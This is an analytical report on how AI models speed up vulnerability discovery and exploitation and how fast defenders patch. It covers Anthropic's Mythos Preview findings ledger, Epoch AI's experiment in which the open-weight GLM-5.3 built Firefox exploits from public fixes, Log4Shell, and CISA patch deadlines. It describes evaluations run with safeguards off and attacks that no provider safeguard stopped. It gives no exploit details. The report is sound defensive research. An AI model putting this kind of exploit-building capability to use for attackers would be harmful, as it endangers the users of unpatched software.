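Anthropic updated its public ledger of reported flaws around the start of September, within about a week of the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, went through the new entries for VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities. By then Anthropic's total had risen to 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 were in the ledger:

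- 202 that maintainers had fixed
- 2,096 that Anthropic had reported, with no confirmed fix
- 191 that Anthropic had not yet reported
- 247 that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates

Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches, more than the ledger did. The ledger may have been out of date, since it had received only two bulk updates since May, but that is a guess. The two records also differ on smaller matters, such as how many flaws have an official identification number.

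Garrity divides the 202 fixes by all 26,153 findings and gets 0.8%. This is a reasonable measure of the whole project's progress, although the total includes minor flaws and false alarms. It is an unfair measure of the maintainers' response, because they had never received about nine in ten of the findings. That response is easier to judge from the 2,298 findings that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn, though some of those reports were only days or weeks old.

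The fairest test uses only reports that had passed the 90-day mark. By 20 August, that included all 1,596 reports sent by 22 May. The published totals do not show how many of these reported flaws maintainers had fixed, but the share was at most 31%, excluding withdrawn and duplicate findings. That maximum assumes that every patch and every excluded finding came from this group, which gives 421 fixed out of 1,349.

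| What the share measures | Number of findings | Share fixed, by the ledger (202) | Share fixed, by the dashboard (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress on everything the model flagged | 26,153 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Response to all reports not withdrawn | 2,298 | 9% | 18% |
| Response to reports over 90 days old | 1,349 | at most 15% | at most 31% |

In May, Anthropic could reasonably point out that the 90 days had barely begun. By September, that no longer explained why at least two-thirds of the early reports had no known patch. Some of the flaws may have been fixed without an advisory, but the main reason is probably that maintainers were overloaded, since several had already told Anthropic that they could not keep up.

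### Criticism of the findings

Garrity argues that Mythos Preview exaggerates severity. Of the findings that both the model and the maintainers rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic's own reviewers found a similar problem in May, when they confirmed the rating for only 62.4%. Inflated ratings make it harder for a maintainer with little time to know which report to open first.

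The criticism of the false-alarm rate is weaker. Anthropic says 91.4% of checked findings are real flaws, and Garrity doubts this because the ledger contains more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. But withdrawn findings make up only 9% of the ledger, about what we would expect if Anthropic's figure is right. Rejecting a false report can also take much less time than fixing a real flaw, so false reports may leave the queue first. The final false-alarm rate could still be higher, since most of the reports remain open.

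Individual projects have had worse results. Garrity cites Daniel Stenberg of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of Mythos Preview's five findings for curl, three were false alarms, one was a bug with no security risk, and one was a real vulnerability.

Garrity also criticises how slowly Anthropic reports what it finds. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic told them. The longer Anthropic holds a finding, the more likely somebody else, possibly an attacker, is to discover the same flaw. Anthropic defends the delay by saying that unchecked reports would swamp the maintainers. Both points are right, and without more reviewers and maintainers, Anthropic can reduce one problem only by making the other worse.

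Schneier found something "fishy" in the May figures and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic had said it would publish them once users had installed the patches, because publishing earlier would help attackers. Withholding details of individual flaws until then is standard practice. The risk of helping attackers is a weaker reason for leaving the public totals so hard to reconcile, since correct totals would not help them.

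The unpatched flaws are more dangerous if other models can find them too. Z.ai said in August that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical severity, including some in the Linux kernel. Neither Z.ai nor Anthropic has shown how much their findings overlap. If they overlap heavily, an attacker could use GLM-5.3 to find many of the flaws in Anthropic's queue. Otherwise, an attacker could use it to find many flaws that would remain even after everything in that queue was patched.

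### Owners who could fix their own code

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, and nearly three times the 97 patches that Anthropic could count across all 281 open-source projects on 22 May. Firefox is also open source, but Mozilla has paid engineers who know the program and can decide what goes into the next release.

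Other companies also released more fixes. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, and Microsoft expected its number of new patches to keep growing. By late May, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Anthropic's update does not give the number they had fixed, so the share of the danger they had removed cannot be worked out from it.

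Companies could also find and fix flaws without Mythos Preview. Anthropic had released Claude Security, which scans a company's code and proposes fixes using models already on general sale. In its first three weeks, companies used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, about five times as many as the dashboard recorded for open-source projects in five months. The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not give the severity of the companies' flaws or the amount of code scanned.

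Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to ownership. A company that finds a flaw in its own code can change the code at once. With open-source software, an outsider usually has to check the finding and write a report, and then a volunteer has to find time to fix the flaw. AI can draft the patch in both cases, but the company already employs someone to test and approve it.

The results suggest that AI can considerably shorten the time defenders need where one organisation controls all the steps. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. If the people who test and approve fixes can work only twice as fast, though, the whole process speeds up by much less than that. For example, if a team used to spend ten weeks finding a group of flaws and ten weeks fixing them, these gains would cut the total from 20 weeks to six, with five of those spent on fixing.

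Faster discovery can make matters worse for overloaded maintainers, who receive more reports but have no more time, so each report waits longer. Aspen Digital describes the same limits across the industry: checking findings, maintainers' capacity, and users' ability to keep up with so many patches.

Efforts to add capacity started late or were small. Anthropic partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort and process bug reports. The US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house for coordinating work on vulnerabilities, on 14 July, 98 days into the 143-day window. Aspen Digital found no public details of how Gold Eagle would check or prioritize patches. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, but scanning produces more findings without giving maintainers more time to fix them.

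Anthropic also advised organisations to use protections that do not depend on any single patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help staff notice an intrusion. These measures can limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet, so they are a more general defence than the thousands of separate patches.

### What people had forecast

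Most published forecasts gave defenders more time than they got. Lindner, whom Fortune quoted six days after the announcement, expected China to have its own version of Mythos in five or six months and an open-source version to follow within a year or two. GLM-5.3 fit both descriptions, and Z.ai published its weights in under five months. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cited an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones, which would have put a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview in early November.

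Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, was also too optimistic. He told the Confidential Computing Summit in San Francisco that advanced hacking abilities could reach open-weight models within 7 to 10 months, according to Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026), published on 24 June. Counted from that date, that meant between late January and late April 2027. The article also gives 7 to 10 months as Anthropic's estimate of the current lag. Counted from the date of Mythos Preview, that lag would end between early November 2026 and early February 2027. GLM-5.3's weights came out about nine weeks after the article, before either period began.

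Clinton may have meant abilities beyond those of Mythos Preview, since Anthropic had released Mythos 5 earlier that month. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test of that version of the forecast than GLM-5.3, which scored well below Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, a little over four months after the article. The forecast was therefore probably too long on this reading as well, at least for attacks on networks.

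Because of these errors, a company that expected seven months and scheduled its last fixes for early November would have been exposed for about ten weeks. Anthropic's warning in May was vaguer but more useful, because Anthropic told organisations to expect similar models soon and to shorten their patching times at once.

Forecasts of what happens after open models catch up are harder to judge. Clinton predicted a "permanent defender advantage" once software companies use AI at every stage of development and remove flaws before customers receive the product. In its May update, Anthropic made a similar prediction but warned of a dangerous interim in which AI finds flaws faster than people patch them. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), published three days after Mythos Preview was announced, predicted that within 24 months AI would find vast numbers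 of old, unnoticed bugs and chain them into exploits. The prediction about finding bugs was already coming true by May.

The queue of reports gives a rough idea of how long the interim could last for open-source software. The dashboard's count of patches rose from 97 on 22 May to 421 in early September, or about 22 a week. At that rate, maintainers would need until about the end of April 2027 to fix half of the 2,298 flaws in the ledger that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn, eight months after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. More staff or better AI-written patches could bring the date forward, but Anthropic had not yet reported most of the flaws Mythos Preview had found.

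## Firefox: the days between a published fix and an updated browser

Browser makers usually release a fix within days or weeks, a much shorter time than most estimates of the open-weight lag. But the corrected code is often public before users get the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had built working attacks from such fixes against six Firefox versions in a row, each in under two days.

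The open-weight lag gave browser makers time to speed up their releases, and they did. But attackers can now download a capable model, so every time the makers publish a fix, they have to get it into users' browsers before attackers exploit the flaw.

### How a fix reaches users

Firefox's developers add a fix to the main copy of the code, where anyone can read it. Mozilla's *Pocket Guide* describes three versions of the code: the main copy, a beta version for testing, and the release version that most people use. A fix can take weeks to pass through all three. An urgent fix can go out sooner in a dot release, a small update between major versions. Mozilla builds the update, tests it and sends it out in stages. Firefox downloads it in the background and applies it when the user restarts the browser.

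Chrome's fixes follow a similar route. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) puts the time for assessing, fixing, testing and releasing at one to two days. That presumably applies to urgent fixes, since Google also says that fixes typically take weeks to get from the main code to the version most users run. The update then takes effect only when the user restarts Chrome, which people put off because it interrupts their work. Google says this delay can add significantly to the risk, but gives no figure for it.

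A public fix helps attackers because it changes only a small part of a very large program. Anyone who compares the code before and after can see where the flaw was, and often what kind of mistake caused it. Mozilla tries to make fixes less conspicuous by describing them as ordinary improvements, according to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (KIberblick, 2026), an article on a German AI news site. Mozilla also keeps detailed bug reports private until most users have updated (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026), but anyone can still read the changed code.

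In the past, defenders could rely on attackers being slow, because working out an attack from a patch took scarce expertise. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how long it took. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking equipment, took about two weeks. Of 25 such flaws that the security company Mandiant studied in 2020, 16 had taken attackers a month or more to exploit.

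### Closed models and 39 patches

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to know how much AI had shortened this work, so they took 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. These patches were released to users a median of 19 days after they became public.

Six Claude models received the patches, with Anthropic's safeguards turned off. Each model had to trigger the flaw, to prove it had found and understood the mistake, and then build a full exploit. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It built eight exploits in roughly 12 hours, and the first took just under an hour. Mozilla had published the fix for that flaw 18 days before releasing it in a browser update, so an attacker with Mythos Preview could have had a working exploit for almost all of that time.

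The other models were much worse at building exploits. Opus 4.8 triggered 11 flaws but built only two exploits, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the remaining two built none.

The researchers then repeated the test on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models worked from the compiled programs, which are much harder to understand. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws and turned eight into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, while no other model completed an exploit. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

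Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Organisations often use such ratings to decide what to patch first, so ratings based on what human attackers can do may now lead them to delay some urgent patches.

The Firefox test was easier than a real attack in two ways. The researchers told the models which code changes were security fixes and how severe the flaws were. They also ran the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser and its protections. The results therefore show how quickly AI could do the most specialised part of the work, but not whether it could attack a complete browser.

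### An open-weight model against the whole browser

Epoch AI's experiment removed both of these advantages. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 a complete Firefox browser and the information that was public when each version came out. The model had to work out which code changes were security fixes, and it had up to 48 hours for each attempt.

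GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. In each case, opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer, possibly including saved passwords. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and no provider's safeguards stopped the work.

The low price is a little misleading, because Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including building a realistic test environment and running preliminary tests. That is at least roughly $17,000 for each of the six versions. A new attacker might have to pay for some of that preparation, but only once, and could sell or share the result. The total is therefore a better guide to the cost of getting started than to the cost of attacking the next version, which is likely to be closer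 to $1,000.

The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Faster delivery of public fixes would have removed only the first flaw, so the experiment does not test the patch gap alone. But GLM-5.3 found the second flaw again in every attempt that needed it, according to KIberblick, so it was not much of an obstacle. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks substantially harder but did not establish whether the method still works on that version.

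Success on all six versions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a method that worked on one version was likely to work on the next. The six were three major releases, each followed by one small update, and all came out within 40 days. They shared most of their code, and at least some shared the same unpublished flaw.

The team spent about another $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome, which failed. Chrome may be harder to attack, but Ament and colleagues warn against relying on that, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro as a candidate, and Moonshot published its weights five days later. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

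Even with these limits, the experiment is good evidence that Mozilla cannot assume attackers will need weeks to build an attack. It used a model that anyone can download against a complete browser, and the attacks were ready well before many fixes would normally ship.

### Faster releases

Browser makers had been shortening their release intervals for years. Chrome's patch gap averaged 35 days before version 77, according to TweakTown's *Google gets serious about making its Chrome browser more secure*. Google then moved to security updates every two weeks, and later every week. Android Authority reports that major versions of Chrome came every six weeks until 2021 and every four weeks after that.

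The changes came faster in 2026:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 6 May | Mozilla announces weekly dot releases, instead of one scheduled between major versions |
| 30 July | Google reports that it is testing two Chrome security updates a week |
| 1 September | Firefox moves from a major version every four weeks to one every two weeks |
| 8 September | Chrome makes the same move |

Google explicitly gave faster, AI-assisted attacks as a reason, while Mozilla's reasons were more ordinary. Donal Meehan, who announced the weekly schedule, wrote that finished fixes were waiting weeks to ship and that Mozilla was already making more than one dot release per cycle, but at unpredictable times (Meehan (2026), in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*). Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) mentions as many as six dot releases for Firefox 152. The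 new schedules therefore partly formalized Mozilla's existing practice, which probably helped it change so quickly.

A shorter interval reduces the time in which an attack works, but it has to be very short to prevent the attack altogether. Suppose an attacker starts as soon as a fix becomes public and needs either 12 or 48 hours, the fastest time and the time limit in Epoch AI's experiment. The attack then works for the rest of the wait until release:

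| Time from public fix to release | Days exposed if the attack takes 12 hours | Days exposed if it takes 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 35 days (Chrome's average before version 77) | 34.5 | 33 |
| 19 days (median for the Firefox patches in Anthropic's test) | 18.5 | 17 |
| 7 days (longest wait with weekly updates) | 6.5 | 5 |
| 3.5 days (longest wait with two updates a week) | 3 | 1.5 |

The last two rows assume that every fix goes into the next update, but some will miss it because they need more testing or Mozilla skips a scheduled release. Mozilla has kept its quality requirements the same, and it has good reason to, since a faulty update could break the browser for many of Firefox's 200 million users.

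Large batches of fixes make the problem worse. Each fix makes the browser safer once users have it, but until then it can help attackers find the flaw. An attacker needs only one or two usable flaws and can choose among all the fixes waiting to ship. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined, and Mozilla's batches also grew when it began using Mythos Preview.

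### The wait after release

Automatic updates do not reach everyone at once, and the table does not include this delay. Xiao and colleagues report that Windows Autopatch, for example, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and does not force a restart until day 11. They consider this fast by current standards.

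A browser is easier to update than an operating system, because restarting it takes seconds. But many people leave a browser open for days, and Firefox and Chrome normally don't apply an update until it is closed. If browsers took the same seven days to reach 90% of users, a fix that waited a week for release would reach them in two weeks, only about an eighth of the four-month short window.

Google is trying to update Chrome without users having to restart it themselves. It is developing a way to replace parts of the browser while it is running, and since version 150, Chrome on Macs has restarted by itself when an update is waiting and no windows are open. These changes may protect users more than releasing updates even more often, because an update protects users only once it is installed.

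### Keeping fixes private until they ship

Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes out of public code until the update is ready. This would close the gap before release without requiring faster testing. They also advise against publishing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine.

If open-source projects hid their fixes, outside contributors could not review them, and a small project may have no private system for testing them. Secrecy would also have to start early. In August, according to KIberblick, somebody scanned a proposed security fix by a maintainer of the programming language OCaml ten minutes after it appeared. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the patch was public, working from a rough idea of what the flaw was about. If a rumour is enough to find a flaw, developers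 have to keep their discussion of it private as well as the code.

A private fix stops being secret when the update ships, because attackers can then compare the new program with the old one. Anthropic's Windows test showed that a closed model can do this without the source code. Epoch AI has not tested whether open-weight models can do it too, but expects them to improve. Keeping fixes private until release could therefore deny attackers most of the time they have before the update ships, but they would still have the days before users install it.

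### What the lag can buy

The open-weight lag no longer protects individual browser fixes, even though a two-week defence fits inside the shortest estimate of that lag. Since Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, attackers have had the model before each new fix appears, so each one has to reach users in the time it takes to build and deliver an attack. By the subtraction used for other defences, if a fix takes 14 days to reach most users and an attack takes two, the exposure lasts 12 days.

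The lag was more useful for changing how browser makers release software. Mozilla announced weekly updates 29 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and was releasing them by early June, more than eleven weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out. The two-week schedule for major versions began just after the weights came out, about two months after it was announced. Barry found that GLM-5.3 trails closed models in hacking by six to seven months, which is far longer than either change took.

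All six versions in Epoch AI's experiment came out after these changes, and GLM-5.3 still produced an attack on each. Mozilla had sped up its updates in time, but not by enough. Browser makers will probably also need to make flaws rarer or harder to exploit, so that fewer published fixes help attackers. Google is rewriting some of Chrome's most error-prone parts in Rust and adding protections to the older code, but most of Chrome is still written in C++, and this work will take years.

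Browsers are also among the easiest programs to keep up to date. Router software and phone operating systems often take weeks or months to update, and factory equipment and medical devices may have to wait for scheduled maintenance. An attack that takes two days to build could keep working for much longer on these systems and in organisations that are slow to install fixes.

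## Log4Shell: how long available fixes stay uninstalled

Log4j is a free software component that records what a program is doing, such as who has logged in or what has gone wrong. Developers have built it into thousands of products. In December 2021 the public learned of a flaw, known as Log4Shell, that let an attacker take over a machine by getting Log4j to record a single line of text. The volunteers who maintain Log4j released a fix the next day. Years later, many organisations were still using versions without the fix.

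Browsers mostly update themselves, but organisations usually have to find, test and install fixes for their other software. Recent data suggest that organisations patch about 60% to 90% of affected machines within four months when attackers are known to use a flaw. Roughly a tenth of affected machines seem to stay unpatched however long the open-weight lag is.

### From report to fix

The flaw came from a feature that Log4j's maintainers accepted from a contributor in 2013. The feature let Log4j look up information on other computers while writing a log entry. An attacker could type a specially written address into a login form, for example, and Log4j would fetch code from that address and run it.

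A US government panel investigated what happened next. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) gives these dates:

- 24 November 2021: an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reports the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j
- 5 December: the maintainers add a fix to Log4j's public code
- 9 December: a Chinese security company posts a screenshot of an exploit, and reports of attacks follow
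- 10 December: Apache releases the corrected version
- 14 to 28 December: Apache releases three more upgrades, because researchers keep finding related flaws

Anyone could read the fix four days before the flaw became widely known. The Board suspected that the security company, or someone connected to it, had found the flaw by studying a test version of the fix, but could not confirm this. If so, publishing the fix revealed the flaw, which is also a problem for Firefox now.

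Attackers needed almost no time to prepare. One company saw a jump in scanning for vulnerable machines less than two hours after the flaw became public. Five days later, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second.

### Why installing the fix took so long

Many organisations did not know where they had Log4j. It often sits several layers deep inside other products, where common scanning tools can miss it, and Apache keeps no list of Log4j's users. A software bill of materials lists a product's components, so in theory it would show where Log4j is. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that used such lists, and none reported finding Log4j that way.

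Organisations that found a vulnerable product often had to wait for the vendor to update it. They then had to decide how much testing to do, since an upgrade can break a system people depend on. Because of the extra upgrades in December, some teams had to repeat this work within days.

One US cabinet department spent 33,000 staff hours on Log4Shell, about as much as 16 people work in a year. Organisations also postponed other work, including fixes for other flaws.

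The organisations that responded best already had an inventory of their software and staff who knew what to do. Israel's cyber agency said it responded quickly because of the staff it had assigned to critical infrastructure. Pressure from regulators may have helped too. The US Federal Trade Commission warned in January 2022 that it would pursue companies that left consumer data at risk, and anecdotal reports suggest that many companies acted because of the warning. An inventory is useful against any later flaw, so it is worth building before attackers get a better model.

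Before they could upgrade, some organisations protected themselves by deleting the vulnerable file, blocking suspicious traffic or disconnecting machines, so an unpatched copy of Log4j is not always open to attack. By July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4Shell, and attackers had used the flaw less than many experts expected. But few victims have to report attacks, so some may have gone unnoticed.

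### How many vulnerable copies remain

When the Board published its review on 11 July 2022, seven months after the fix, many organisations had still not finished patching. Seven months is also the middle estimate of the open-weight lag. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain for "perhaps a decade or longer".

So far the forecast looks reasonable. In 2022, Sonatype, which tracks open-source components, found that 40% of Log4j downloads were vulnerable versions. By 2024 the share had fallen to 13%, according to SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. It was still about 13% in 2025, or roughly 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads, according to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*.

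SC Media describes the 2024 figure as a share of installations, but compares it with the 2022 download figure, so the 2024 figure probably also refers to downloads. Downloads are an imperfect measure of what organisations are running, because automated systems can download the same component every time they rebuild a program, and one neglected project may count thousands of times. The downloads do show that developers are still putting the flaw into newly built software, so old machines are only part of the problem.

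The security company Contrast Security came closer to counting running copies by monitoring applications in use. In late 2024 it found vulnerable versions of Log4j in 12% of Java applications, according to ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*. Some of those applications received more than 4,000 probes a month from people looking for the flaw. Many Java applications do not use Log4j, so the vulnerable share of those that do must be higher than 12%.

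### How fast organisations patch now

Log4Shell was an emergency that made headlines worldwide. For a more typical picture, researchers use the list that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps of flaws attackers are known to have exploited.

Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches covers more than 13,000 organisations. These organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers broke in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, making them the most common way in for the first time in the report's history, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

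Qualys, a security company that supplied some of Verizon's data, used survival analysis to track the share of cases still open after CISA lists a flaw, counting each flaw on each machine as a separate case (Abbasi 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). In 2025, 35% of cases were still open after 28 days, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% had no prospect of being closed soon.

The median time from detecting a case to closing it stayed at nine days, and organisations closed more cases than ever, but the total number of cases grew from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached its limit and that organisations need to automate it. Qualys has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the data do suggest that the backlog grows as the number of flaws rises.

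Slow patching is a bad sign for defenders, because AI is making flaws much easier to find. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Microsoft set a new record for security updates in three consecutive monthly releases. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to use, and 107 days to patch other flaws. Its data date from February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

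The medians of 9, 43 and 87 days differ partly because they measure different things. If an organisation patches 99 machines in a week and the last one in three months, Qualys records 99 quick fixes, but the organisation has taken three months to patch the flaw fully. Moody's also starts counting when the flaw becomes public, while Qualys starts when its customer detects it. Qualys's customers pay for help finding flaws, so they probably patch faster than most organisations.

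### How soon attacks begin

In May 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted many hospitals in England, 59 days after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited. The worm spread from machine to machine by itself and locked people's files for ransom. At the pace Moody's measured, more than half of organisations' known-exploited flaws would still be unpatched after 59 days.

Attackers now often start sooner. VulnCheck identified 495 flaws with newly recorded attacks in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows when the earliest known attack on each took place:

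| First known attack | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day the flaw was published | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year later | 148 | 30% |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. That is close to the 87 days that organisations take to patch such flaws, although the two figures come from different samples. The last row of the table shows that attackers still use flaws that became public more than a year ago, so systems left unpatched that long are still at risk.

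Other sources give much shorter times. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Google's security researchers found that the average time from a patch to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). A negative number means that attacks began before a patch existed, so faster installation could not have prevented the first of them.

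All these figures leave out the many flaws that nobody is known to have attacked. They also reflect when the first victim was attacked, and most organisations will not be the first. An average can also mislead, because a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull it below zero.

It is unclear how much AI has contributed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. But the share of flaws attacked on or before the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23%. VulnCheck also counted only one flaw that was found through Project Glasswing and used by attackers. VulnCheck researcher Garrity took this as evidence that the best models were helping defenders more than attackers. However, these figures end in June 2026, before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights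 in August.

### CISA's deadlines

CISA can order most civilian US agencies to patch, and in December 2021 it gave them two weeks to deal with Log4Shell. A month earlier, according to the security company Tenable, it had set general deadlines of two weeks for recent flaws on its list and six months for older ones.

In June 2026 CISA replaced these with deadlines that depend on the risk. In its announcement, CISA (2026) warned that AI might further reduce the time between a patch and an attack. Agencies now have to check three conditions: whether people can reach the machine from the internet, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives them full control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out every combination, which reduces to this:

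| Deadline | Flaw on CISA's list | Flaw not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | at least two conditions hold | all three hold |
| 14 days | one or none holds | the machine is reachable and one other condition holds |
| 60 days | does not apply | only reachability holds, or the attack can be automated but the machine is not reachable |
| Next major upgrade | does not apply | the machine is not reachable and the attack cannot be automated |

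Under CISA's directive on prioritizing security updates, an agency would have three days to fix Log4Shell on a public web server. In most three-day cases involving a listed flaw, the agency also has to check whether attackers have already broken in. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that an agency can change the deadline for a machine by taking that machine off the internet.

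The new system saves work by letting agencies postpone less urgent fixes. When CISA tried it at one large agency, only 1% of cases fell into the three-day group, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. That split may not last if AI lets attackers automate more of their work. CISA's rules don't let agencies wait for an upgrade to fix a flaw that attackers can exploit automatically, so those cases would get a deadline of at most 60 days.

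FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use, already tells providers to assume that attacks can be automated unless they have evidence otherwise. It had planned to make its new patching rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. After CISA's announcement, FedRAMP (2026) moved these dates to December 2026 and March 2027.

Agencies do not have to meet CISA's new deadlines until 7 December 2026, so there are no results yet. There also seems to be no public figure for how often they met the old ones, and SecurityWeek reports that CISA did not penalise agencies that missed them. Organisations in general would often have missed the old two-week limit. In the Qualys data, 35% of cases were still open after 28 days, twice that long. Federal agencies may have been faster because they had a deadline, but that is a guess.

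### Hospitals and industrial equipment

Some hospital and factory equipment is much harder to update than an office computer. A hospital usually cannot install a fix on a scanner or an infusion pump until the manufacturer has tested it with that device. It may then have to take the device out of use during the update. Some devices keep working for years after the makers of their software stop releasing fixes.

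Attackers do not face these limits. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that a ransomware group can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot, according to The Next Web. Measurements are scarce, though. The Cyber Safety Review Board did not manage to cover medical devices in its 90-day review and warned that their makers and users may have experienced Log4Shell differently.

In a factory or power station, the delay often depends on when the operator can stop the process. Suppose a plant stops for maintenance once a year, fixes become available evenly through the year, and the operator installs every available fix at each stop. About a third of fixes would then be installed within four months, 58% within seven, and all within 12, well inside the 18-month window. If a supplier first took six months to test each fix, the longest wait would be 18 months, and no fix would be installed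 within four months.

Operators can reduce the risk sooner by separating such equipment from the internet. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the number of Danfoss controllers in France reachable from the internet fell by 71% in October 2026 after a cyberattack. Owners had probably disconnected many of them. This suggests that owners can isolate equipment quickly once they see the danger, although many here apparently waited until after the attack.

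Isolation works less well for equipment that connects a network to the outside world, such as routers and the gateways staff use to log in remotely, because it has to stay reachable. This equipment typically cannot run the usual intrusion-detection software. Espionage groups deliberately target it, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

### What fits in four, seven and eighteen months

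A simple formula gives a rough estimate of how much patching organisations can finish in each window. Let $s(t)$ be the share of machines still unpatched after $t$ days:

$$s(t) = p + (s_0 - p)\times 2^{-t/h}$$

Here $s_0$ is the share of machines unpatched at the start and $p$ is the share that nobody ever patches. The half-life, $h$, is the time organisations take to patch half of the machines that they haven't yet patched but eventually will.

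For example, if the share of machines without the fix halves every 30 days, about 6% still lack it after four months and less than 1% after seven. If 15% of machines never get the fix and the rest follow the same half-life, about 20% lack it after four months and 16% after seven, so the extra three months make little difference.

The Qualys data allow a more realistic estimate. Organisations had already patched 12% of cases when CISA listed the flaws, 35% were open after 28 days, and about 9% stayed open. These figures fit a half-life of about 17 days. Moody's measured a slower pace, with a median of 87 days, which gives a half-life of about 76 days assuming that 9% of cases again stay open.

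| Inputs | Unpatched after 4 months | After 7 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: 30-day half-life, every machine patched | 6% | under 1% | almost none |
| Illustration: 30-day half-life, 15% never patched | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Qualys data | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Moody's median with the Qualys tail | 39% | 22% | 10% |

The measured rows suggest that 61% to 90% of patching is done within four months, 78% to 91% within seven, and about 90% within 18. A longer lag would hardly help the organisations that Qualys tracks, because they do most of the patching they will ever do in the first four months. Slower organisations would gain much more, since extending the lag from four months to seven would cut their unpatched share from 39% to 22%.

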